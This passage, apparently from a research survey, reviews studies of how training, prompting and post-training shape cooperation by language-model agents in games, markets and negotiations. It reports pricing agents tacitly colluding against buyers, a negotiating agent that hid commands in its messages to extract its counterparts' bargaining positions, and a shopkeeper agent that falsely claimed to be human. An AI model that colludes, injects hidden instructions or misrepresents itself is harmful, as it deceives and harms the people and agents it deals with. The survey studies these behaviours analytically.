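Further tests support the suspicion about names and positions. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, the selfish model looked moral and the models trained on moral rewards looked worse. New names did not fully solve the problem, because the cooperative option, "action3", still came before "action4" in numerical order and in the payoff table. When the researchers reversed the table's rows and columns, the selfish model again seemed more cooperative than the models trained on moral rewards.

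The models' habits also persisted when there were no payoffs. Most of the trained models gave one of the two names more than 80 per cent of the time when asked to choose between action3 and action4 in an unspecified "game", and the deontological model strongly favoured action3. Tennant and colleagues suggest that a value may have spread to games in general, but acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to pick the lower-numbered action.

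The best evidence that the models learned a broader lesson comes from a prompt about two flatmates, in which action3 meant cleaning the house together and action4 meant waiting for the other to clean alone. The models trained on moral rewards leaned towards cleaning, and the selfish model leaned towards waiting. These preferences were weaker than in the numerical games, and the cooperative option still had the lower-numbered label.

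*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to establish that the models had generalised. The defective coordination result strengthens this objection, since the model failed in a game that looked almost identical to its training game. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) extends the method to models of 8 to 27 billion parameters and adds a version that rewards the quality of a model's moral reasoning, as scored by another model. Rewarding the reasoning could help if it led a model to take the payoffs into account, but a model could also learn to write a good moral argument for the same action regardless of the payoffs.

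### Training in groups

The choice of training game may matter as much as the reward. *Pedagogical Games*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards on games that contained only numbers and no moral language. Training on repeated public goods games reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35 per cent. Training on pairwise reciprocity games did not produce this improvement. The benefit also depended on matching the complexity of the training game to the model's ability.

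The difference may arise because a model can do well in a pairwise game by copying its partner's last move. In a public goods game, each contribution affects several players, who may all have behaved differently, so the model has no single move to copy and may learn more about the effects of its own action. This is only a guess, but it fits with how little Tennant and colleagues' model learned about payoffs from pairwise training.

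A fall in harmful actions is a more practical result than a high score in another small game, but it measures only part of correct transfer. A model that avoids harm can still concede too often, trust a partner who has cheated it, or fail to compete when its principal wants it to.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade others to cooperate. They used the Red-Black Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, team members argue in turn and then vote. Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game lasts ten rounds, with payoffs multiplied by 3, 5 and 10 in rounds five, eight and ten.

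Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a selection of cooperative arguments that a larger model, Kimi-K2, had generated in 10,000 games. One trained "seed" agent among four unmodified teammates raised cooperation from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent in stories that had not appeared in training. The seed's arguments mattered more than its vote, since cooperation fell to 38 per cent when it could announce its choice but not defend it.

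Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model, without further training, to Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one of the two faster than the other, so trade can help both sides, but an agent can also agree to a trade and then not honour it. The researchers told every agent to behave as an exploiter. When every agent in the population was trained, 91.5 per cent of encounters led to a completed trade, compared with 21.6 per cent among unmodified agents. Of the trained agents, 85 per cent died of old age instead of starvation, compared with 13 per cent of the unmodified agents.

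The cooperative behavior transferred to a very different environment and persisted even when the agents were instructed to behave badly. However, trained agents met only other trained agents in Sugarscape, so none of them faced an exploiter. They may be easy to exploit, because Hsing and colleagues kept training examples in which the agent cooperated regardless of what its opponent had done, and removed those that used retaliatory reasoning. In the Red-Black Game, a team that always cooperated against constant defectors would lose 150 points, while a team that also defected would lose 75. Mixing trained agents with unmodified exploiters in Sugarscape would show whether the same weakness appears there.

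Hsing and colleagues also tracked each agent's "identity leaning", a number from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism) that the agents adjusted as they reflected on their encounters. They interpret a shift among the trained agents as evidence of a disposition that reshapes beliefs. But the shift was only 0.046 from a starting point of −0.8, so the trained agents still rated themselves as strongly self-interested, even though they traded successfully.

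### Learning to expect defection

Transfer can also undermine cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tried to prepare four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) for a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. The models first played a three-round, two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, then a three-round public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the results and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the next prompt without changing the models' weights.

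| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three games in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| All three games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The planned sequence lowered payoffs by 27.4 per cent compared with no preparation. One DeepSeek player cited the lesson from the four-player dilemma as its reason for defecting in the first round. Defection is the selfish choice in a three-round game with a known end, but the final game was longer and allowed punishment, so players had more reason to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou call such reasoning "learned pessimism" and found it in 62 per cent of the reasoning they classified. When they replaced the strategic lessons with generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the share was below 5 per cent.

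Both groups had played the same sequence of games, so the comparison with neutral lessons shows that the written summaries lowered the payoffs, though it is less clear how. Madmoun and Lahlou list a cooperation rate of zero for both groups, so the difference in payoffs must come from something their measure missed, such as partial contributions or less punishment. The exact size of the loss is also uncertain. In another of their experiments, what appears to be the same final game without preparation produced an average of 184.4, and the average after the planned sequence was only 17 per cent lower.

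The same study shows that cooperation is not a reliable measure of success. Letting players exchange a one-word message before the public goods game raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou found that players who signalled a willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier on contributions of 4 instead of 1.6, communication led everyone to contribute and slightly increased payoffs.

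### Reciprocity that survives a new partner

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tried to train language models to reciprocate, because an agent that maximises the players' total payoff is easy to exploit. It used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that needs much less computation than LOLA.

The method relies on "advantages", which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent would normally expect. If A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, ordinary learning makes player 1's action in round t more likely in proportion to A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

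A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

Here γ gives less weight to distant rounds and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well player 1 has recently been doing. Learning favours actions that also benefit player 2 when the sum is positive, and actions that hurt player 2 when it is negative. The agent therefore learns to reward partners who treat it well and punish those who don't.

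Piche and colleagues applied this to Qwen-2.5-7B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. In Trust-and-Split, one of the bargaining games, two players claim shares of ten coins in each round. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values each coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The pair does best if the players honestly reveal their hands and give all the coins to whoever values them more. This earns each player an average of 50 per round. If both always claim everything, they split the coins and average 27.5.

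| First player and partner | First player's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum, with itself | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum, with a selfish agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal, with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal, with a selfish agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal, with an agent trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agent trained on the sum did best with a copy of itself and worst against a selfish agent. The reciprocal agent scored about 8 points lower with its own copy but lost little to the selfish agent. It also exploited the agent trained on the sum somewhat, so its reciprocity was not purely defensive. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

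Piche and colleagues then trained selfish agents against fixed opponents. One learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, sometimes by telling it that scissors beats rock. Another, trained against the reciprocal agent, learned that cooperating worked best.

Piche and colleagues trained separate agents for each game and tested them only in that game. These agents transferred their behaviour to new partners, but the results don't show whether a reciprocal agent trained in another game would avoid the collisions that a copier has in chicken.

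### What ordinary training does to cooperation

Most language models receive no special training in cooperation. Developers train a base model to continue text, fine-tune it on example answers, and often train it further on preferences or rewards. The last two stages, called post-training, could be one source of the large differences in cooperation that Affonso found between released versions. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages in seven model families, for a total of 21 models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

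Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. Across the six games with two actions, seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after fine-tuning on examples, and 10.9 after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in both kinds of post-trained model in all seven families. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-trained models may react more strongly to a defection and return to cooperation less readily, so two copies keep prompting each other to defect.

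Two of the games resemble the stag hunt and chicken. In the assurance game, players choose between a sure payoff and a joint project that pays slightly more if enough people join and nothing otherwise. With two players who must both join, this is a stag hunt in which hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the other player does. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone gets a benefit B if at least one player pays a cost c. With two players, T is B, R and S are both B − c, and P is 0. This is the payoff order of chicken, except that R and S are tied.

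The table shows average cooperation across four incentive levels in each game when models could see forty rounds. In the donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. The common-pool game rewards players for limiting what they take from a shared resource.

| Game | Base | After example training | After preference or reward training |
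|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Post-training lowered cooperation by about 40 points in the donation game, where defecting always earns more in the current round, and by about 10 in the assurance game, where cooperating is the better choice if others do too. Post-trained models also responded more than base models to changes in the incentives. Base models cooperated in about 54 per cent of donation-game rounds whether the total benefit to others was 2.4 or 1.1 times the cost, which looks more like indifference to the payoffs than generosity.

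The post-trained models' defection was still not correct. They were told to maximise their long-run points and that each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another. Even when the benefits were only 1.1 times the cost, a selfish player would do well to keep cooperating with partners who stop cooperating for good after a defection. Defecting would save the cost once but lose a tenth of it in each of about 99 expected future rounds. The models repeatedly defected against their own copies and did badly both for themselves and for the group.

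In the volunteer's dilemma, a lower cooperation rate is not always worse, because one volunteer is enough and every extra one wastes c. If three players each volunteer independently with probability p, their average payoff is B[1 − (1 − p)³] − pc. When c is 0.875 of B, this payoff is highest when p is about 46 per cent. At that value of c, base models volunteered 70 per cent of the time and models with preference or reward training 34 per cent. In this three-player example, those rates would give average payoffs of 0.36B and 0.41B, so the less cooperative models would do better for the group. When c is only 0.125 of B, the rates were 81 and 46 per cent, which would give 0.89B and 0.79B, so the base models would do better.

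Liu and colleagues also gave the models identical records and changed only the instructions about the future. In the common-pool game, telling the models that play would probably continue raised restraint from 44 to 59 per cent. Averaged over all training stages, contributions in the public goods game were about 74 per cent in a final round and 73 per cent when play might continue. The prospect of a later return can't explain the final-round contributions.

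Single decisions did not predict repeated play well. In the volunteer's dilemma, preference or reward training raised one-shot volunteering by 2.7 points on average compared with the earlier fine-tuning, but lowered volunteering in repeated play by 7.3 points. The comparison moved in the same direction in all seven model families. The study covers openly released models, not the much larger ones that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell.

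### Telling a model how much to care

A prompt can give a model a social preference without training. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. Social value orientation measures how people divide points between themselves and a stranger. A person's score is the angle whose tangent is (y − 50)/(x − 50), where x and y are the average points they and the stranger receive over six choices. Someone who cares only about their own points scores near 0 degrees, and someone who cares equally about the stranger's points scores near 45. Each model's prompt contained a real participant's six choices, the resulting score and a label, along with an instruction to act accordingly.

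The models then played two versions of the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking or passing a shared pot. The pot starts at 40 units and grows by 40 after each pass. Taking it ends the game and gives the taker three quarters of it. At the sixth step, passing splits the pot equally in one version and leaves both players with nothing in the other.

That last step tests whether a model has a preference about payoffs or only a habit of passing. With 240 units in the pot, taking gives the two players 180 and 60, while passing gives them 0 each. Earlier in the game, a player who cares about others should pass more readily than a selfish one, but at this step both should take.

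On average, the models followed this pattern. A more prosocial score made them slightly more likely to take at the last step of the zero-ending game, and less likely to take at all other steps in both games. This is the clearest case here of concern for others changing a model's action when the payoffs change. Even so, the fitted chance of taking at that last step was below 100 per cent, though always above 80, and any pass there wasted the whole pot.

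The result shows that models can act on a preference described in the prompt, but not that they have a stable preference of their own. Without the added profile, most models played both versions of the game much the same way, and their own scores on the points task did not predict their play. Those scores also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.4 went from selfish to prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B mostly failed a comprehension test on the rules. All eight models had to answer without reasoning first.

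### Prompts that find a shortcut

Researchers can also have a program search for a prompt that works well. Malenfant (2026) tried this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a game where helping is costly. Each of two agents must choose from its own options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can earn a reward by answering an easy question, or it can pay to discover the other agent's unsafe option and post a warning. Both agents succeed if each chooses its best safe option.

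An optimiser called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the models' prompts to improve the combined score. With Muse Spark 1.1, success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but the agents almost stopped paying for information. The option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the optimised prompts captured this pattern, so the agents could avoid that option without help.

Malenfant then kept the optimised prompts fixed and changed how an option's visible value related to its safety. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when visible value no longer predicted which option was unsafe, and to zero when the lowest-value option was the unsafe one. With the original prompts, the same model succeeded 89 per cent of the time in the first condition and 100 per cent in the second, so the optimisation had removed a cooperative behaviour that would have worked.

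Claude Opus 4.8 reached 100 per cent success with three separately optimised prompts. With one, it paid for information every time and kept succeeding when the pattern changed. With the other two, it relied on the shortcut and failed as Muse had. A tester who measured only success in the original game would have found all three equally cooperative.

Malenfant addressed this by optimising prompts on sets of games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. No rule based on visible values could solve every game in a set, so the agents had to share information to succeed. Agents given these prompts kept sharing information after the pattern changed, although some smaller models still made poor use of the warnings they received.

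In another test, Malenfant gave each agent a stated share of the value of team success and told it to maximise its own payoff. Helping raised the agent's payoff only if its share was greater than 0.35 plus the cost of the information. GPT-5.6 Sol switched between helping and not helping very close to that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98 per cent, although both identified the payoffs correctly every time. In some of their explanations, the Claude models put the other agent's safety first. Helping still benefited the pair in these cases, so whether it was a mistake depends on which standard the tester chose beforehand.

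### Comparing the training target with the result

The table compares what each intervention was meant to instil with the behaviour seen in the test. The last column shows whether the test included a situation in which the cooperative action was wrong.

| Study | Target | What carried over | Was cooperating ever wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues, utilitarian | Highest joint payoff | Mostly a single action | Yes, in defective coordination |
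| Tennant and colleagues, deontological | Not defecting on a cooperator | A response to labelled moves | Yes, in the same game |
| *Pedagogical Games* | Explicit moral rewards | Fewer harmful actions after public goods training | The main result counts only harmful actions |
| Hsing and colleagues | Persuasive, unconditional cooperation | More completed trades | No test against exploiters in Sugarscape |
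| Madmoun and Lahlou | Strategic lessons | An expectation of defection | No, the models cooperated too little |
| Piche and colleagues | Reciprocity | The same strategy with new partners | Only with selfish partners |
| Liu and colleagues | General helpfulness and instruction-following | Less cooperation, especially with long records | Extra volunteers were wasteful |
| Saponara and colleagues | A stated concern for others | More passing, except where it hurt both | Yes, at the last step of one game |
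| Malenfant | Team success | Often a shortcut tied to one pattern | Only for the agent's own payoff |

Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward taught a single action, while the models that Saponara and colleagues tested were given the preference in words and mostly applied it correctly when passing became harmful. Those models were also newer and mostly much larger, so the comparison does not fairly test training against prompting.

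The obvious next experiment would combine the utilitarian reward with payoff tables that change from round to round, so that neither action is always better for the pair. Spiliopoulos found that varied training helped simple networks adapt to each game, and Malenfant's matched sets of games worked on a similar principle. To test transfer, an experimenter could leave one kind of game out of training, shuffle the names and positions of the options, and see whether the model still found the better action.

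None of the training or test games described in this section is zero-sum, so these studies don't show whether a model trained to cooperate would become easier to beat at matching pennies. The fine-tuned models that Tennant, Hsing, Piche and their colleagues used had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and the same rewards might affect larger models differently.

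## Cooperative agents in markets and negotiations

In a market, cooperation between sellers can be collusion at their customers' expense, as in the earlier example of two shops.

### Two sellers and their customers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a standard model of competing sellers that puts numbers on this conflict. Suppose each unit costs $1 to supply and the two sellers charge p₁ and p₂. The first seller then sells

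q₁ = 100 e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units, where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge about $1.47. A single owner of both shops would charge about $1.92. The table shows what happens if these are the only two prices available. The buyers' surplus is the amount by which the goods are worth more to them than they pay, which in this model is 25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator above.

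| Prices | Sellers' profits | Sellers' total | Buyers' surplus | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.7 each | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| One charges $1.47 | 36.8 (low price), 11.8 (high price) | 48.6 | 59.0 | 107.6 |
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 each | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |

For the sellers this is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 36.8, R = 33.7, P = 22.3 and S = 11.8. When both keep their prices high, the sellers gain 22.9 in total and the buyers lose 38.8. An agent that maximises the sellers' total should charge $1.92. If it also counts the buyers' gains and losses, it should charge $1.47 whatever the other seller does.

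Sellers need to care only a little about each other's profits to keep prices high. An agent that puts a weight w on the other seller's profit will match a high price when 33.7(1 + w) is more than 36.8 + 11.8w, which means w is above about 0.14. It needs a w above about 0.72 to keep its price high against a seller who undercuts it. Between those weights, it treats the market as a stag hunt and cooperates if it expects the other seller to.

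Selfish sellers can also keep prices high if they expect to keep competing. Suppose the other seller charges $1.92 until the first price cut and $1.47 forever after. Keeping the price high is then more profitable than undercutting if the chance of another round is above about 0.21. That threshold rises to about 0.39 if the seller can choose the most profitable undercutting price, about $1.66. High prices alone therefore don't show that an agent has a cooperative disposition.

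### Pricing agents told to maximise profit

Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in this market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its top priority was the user's long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding or reveal that the competitor was a computer program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

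One version of the prompt warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, in December 2023 and January 2024, prices were above the competitive level. They were higher with the first version, which brought profits close to the most the two sellers could earn together. GPT-5.2, tested with the first version in February 2026, charged $1.79 on average and earned 27.2 per seller. The study doesn't cover later models.

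To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Both changes also erased some of the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly for a selfish reason, to avoid retaliation.

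That fear may have been exaggerated. With the first prompt, when a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next period. By the same estimates, a permanent 10-cent cut would eventually lower the agent's price by about 2 cents. A seller facing such a mild response at $1.92 would earn more by undercutting, though a large cut might provoke more retaliation than these estimates imply. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, the agent with the more cautious prompt charged more and earned less than its competitor.

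Profit-seeking and too much caution are therefore enough to explain the results, even if GPT-4 had no concern for its competitor. General incompetence is a less likely explanation, since Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it performed well as the only seller in a market. Announcing the last period in advance, as in the repeated dilemmas, would help distinguish selfishness from concern for the competitor.

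The wording of the prompt also mattered in auctions. When two agents bid for an item, those reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for those reminded that higher bids win more often. Here the auctioneer lost money from the bidders' restraint.

Programs that set prices do not always collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* found that most of the simpler learning algorithms it tested settled on competitive prices. Higher prices appeared only when every seller used the same version of certain algorithms, and they disappeared as the number of sellers grew. In Fish and colleagues' main experiments, both sellers also used the same language model.

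Being able to send messages may make collusion easier. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Andon Labs' report was about Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in Affonso's games. A cooperative disposition might explain the collusion, but an agent running a business can also fix prices simply to make money. Separating these explanations would require changing the agent's goal while keeping the market and the messages the same.

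### Training for self-interest or morality

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Every example had different payoffs and included worked reasoning and the best choice for an agent with a particular preference.

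The "rational" version learned from examples that maximised its own expected payoff. The "moral" version learned from examples based half on that payoff and half on what the agent would get if the other player followed the same strategy. The second half is a version of the question "What if everyone did this?", and neither half directly includes the other player's payoff.

Lu and colleagues then tested both versions in the same dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. In the trust game, the second player could only share the proceeds or keep them all. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed an equal or unequal split, and both got only 10 points if the other player rejected it. The table shows how often each agent made each choice, alongside results from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

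| Choice | People | Untuned GPT-4o | Rational | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: return cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: share the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

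The rational version learned never to return cooperation in the dilemma, which was the best choice for its own payoff. Sharing the proceeds in the trust game involves the same sacrifice, giving up T to receive R, yet the model shared them 55 per cent of the time. Training it to be selfish in the dilemma made it worse at pursuing its own interest in the most unequal ultimatum game, where it rejected every offer of 15 points and so received 10. Untuned GPT-4o accepted that offer 54 per cent of the time.

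Even in the dilemma, the rational version always cooperated when it moved first. In one case, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, its stated expectations about the other player implied an average of about 50 points for defecting and 27.5 for cooperating. Lu and colleagues suspect this behavior came from their training examples, many of which they had selected because cooperating first was the best choice. The model seems to have learned to always cooperate first, even though the examples covered 400 different sets of payoffs.

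The pricing test used Fish and colleagues' market and adapted their two prompts. Each result averages the last 20 periods of three runs in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Agent | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Rational | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Moral | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The moral version was the best for buyers, and with the undercutting prompt it charged less than the competitive price of $1.47. Lu and colleagues call this consistent with its moral preference, but the formula they trained it on implies higher prices, because a seller that imagines its competitor copying its price has an extra reason to charge more. Two sellers with this preference, considering one period at a time, would settle at about $1.71.

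The low prices are poor evidence that the moral preference transferred. Both fine-tuned versions charged less than untuned GPT-4o, so fine-tuning itself may have changed how the model handled the task. Training a third version on 400 unrelated examples would help test this. With only three runs per condition, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

### Reaching a deal and keeping value

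Haggling over a price is a fixed-sum game once the two sides are sure to agree, because each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. Until then, both can gain by avoiding a breakdown. A friendly negotiator could therefore do better by reaching more deals, even if it gets less from each.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested this by holding a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One of the three negotiation scenarios was over the price of a chair. The other two, over a tenancy and a job, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

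The table shows what the study's regressions imply for agents with the lowest and highest possible warmth scores, when dominance is zero.

| Outcome | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair: deals reached | 55% | 73% | Yes |
| Chair: value kept per deal | 37.0 | 33.5 | No |
| Chair: value kept per negotiation | 20.4 | 25.3 | No |
| Several issues: deals reached | 57% | 73% | Yes |
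| Several issues: points kept per deal | 1,804 | 1,744 | Yes |
| Several issues: points kept per negotiation | 1,199 | 1,458 | Yes |

Warm agents reached more deals, both when the negotiation covered several issues and when it covered only the price of a chair. With several issues, they kept about 3 per cent less from each deal but earned more overall. In the chair negotiation, the data are not enough to tell whether warmth lowered the value kept per deal. Vaccaro and colleagues write in their summary that warm agents claimed less once they had a deal and dominant agents claimed more, but neither effect was significant in the chair negotiation.

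Warmth in this study also means a friendly manner, which is different from willingness to give way. One prompt with a warmth score of 95 told the agent to thank its counterpart constantly and then offer $0 for a table. A prompt at the cold end just told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. Participants wrote their prompts freely, so the warm ones may have differed from the cold ones in other ways, such as how much guidance they gave. Changing only the tone of an otherwise identical prompt would test warmth better.

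Agents that make more deals don't always gain more value. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agents that gained the most were programs whose aggressive proposals the other players often rejected. The best overall performer in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition did well on both measures, reaching a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranking in the 93rd percentile for value kept. It prepared extensively before negotiating.

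The agent that kept the most value hid commands in its messages that made its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. Those counterparts lost value because they followed the other side's instructions, but someone who saw only the final price could mistake this for generosity.

### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

The same ambiguity arises in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that Anthropic set up with Andon Labs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran. Under the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money over time, and mischievous employees goaded the agent into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

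This was clearly wrong by the standard in the agent's instructions, but it has at least four possible explanations. The agent may have cared about its customers. It may have treated their requests as orders, since developers train such models to help the person they are talking to. It may have hoped that generosity would bring customers back, although that is a weak reason to sell at a substantial loss. Or it may have tracked its costs poorly. The agent also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. Anthropic reports that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

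The episode had no control, so it shows only that this model could be talked into selling at a loss under these instructions, not how often other customers would succeed or which explanation is right. Anthropic later gave the shopkeeper an AI "CEO" that set goals and approved strategies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, though overall results were mixed. Closer supervision could have caused these drops without changing the shopkeeper's disposition, and other differences between the two phases may also have contributed.

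A controlled version could give identical shopkeepers the same requests and change one thing at a time. Displaying each item's cost before every sale would reduce losses from poor bookkeeping. To separate obedience from concern for the customer, the experiment could have a customer insist on a deal that is plainly bad for them, such as paying twice the listed price. An obedient shopkeeper would take the money, while one that cared about the customer would object.

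## How an agent can infer which game it is in

Most of the players described so far knew their payoffs or could have worked them out. Outside an experiment, an agent may have to act before it knows its payoffs. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to share their test data. This is a stag hunt if the data are useful only when combined, and a prisoner's dilemma if a company can profit from the other's data while withholding its own. An agent acting for one company may not know which game it is in.

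### Turning an unknown game into a hidden type

In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse such cases with the ordinary tools of game theory. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the device as a chance move added to the start of the game:

1. Chance gives each player a type, using probabilities that all the players know. A type settles a player's payoffs and anything else that only that player knows.
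2. Each player sees their own type but not the others'.
3. Each player chooses an action, judging it by its average payoff over the types the others might have.

The players now face one larger game with a hidden fact, and they can revise their beliefs about that fact as evidence arrives. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. In equilibrium, no type of any player can gain by changing only its own action. Garrido-Merchán points out that reinforcement learning researchers use the same construction when they treat an unknown feature of the environment as a hidden part of its state.

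The hidden fact can also be something that neither player sees, such as whether the game is the stag hunt (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0) or the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Suppose the partner cooperates 80 per cent of the time in either game. The agent's average payoffs are then:

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Defect | 2.8 | 4.2 |
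| Gain from cooperating | 0.4 | −1.8 |

If q is the chance that the game is the stag hunt, cooperating pays when 0.4q is more than 1.8(1 − q), which means that q must exceed 1.8/2.2, or about 82 per cent. More generally, cooperating pays when the chance of the favourable game exceeds

loss ÷ (loss + gain)

where the loss is what cooperating costs in the wrong game and the gain is what it earns in the right one.

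The required chance depends heavily on how often the partner cooperates. It falls to 67 per cent if the partner always cooperates, and rises to 100 per cent if the partner cooperates only two thirds of the time. If the partner cooperates less often than that, a selfish agent should defect in both games, so it doesn't need to know which one it is in. A sum-maximiser with a partner who cooperates 80 per cent of the time doesn't need to know either, because it should cooperate in both games.

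A selfish agent with the 80 per cent partner can gain from knowing which game it is in. At even odds, its best choice is to defect, which earns an average of 3.5 a round. If it could find out the game first, it would average 3.7, a gain of 0.2. The gain peaks at about 0.33 when the agent is at the 82 per cent threshold, and falls to zero when the agent is already certain.

This method works only if the agent's list of possible games includes the true one. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game used earlier. An agent that considers only the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma would see payoffs of about 3 in chicken and become nearly certain that it was in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other driver then started going straight every time, the agent would go straight too and get 0, when swerving would have given it 1.

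### Learning from noisy payoffs

Suppose the agent starts at even odds and both players cooperate for a while. The payoff averages 4 in the stag hunt and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but random noise with a standard deviation of 1 blurs each observation. If the noise follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule says that a payoff of x multiplies the odds of the stag hunt by e^(x − 3.5). A payoff of 3.5 is equally likely in either game and changes nothing. Here is one possible sequence:

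| Round | Payoff | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Chance of stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.00 | 3.00 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.67 | 2.01 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.46 | 4.95 to 1 | 83% |

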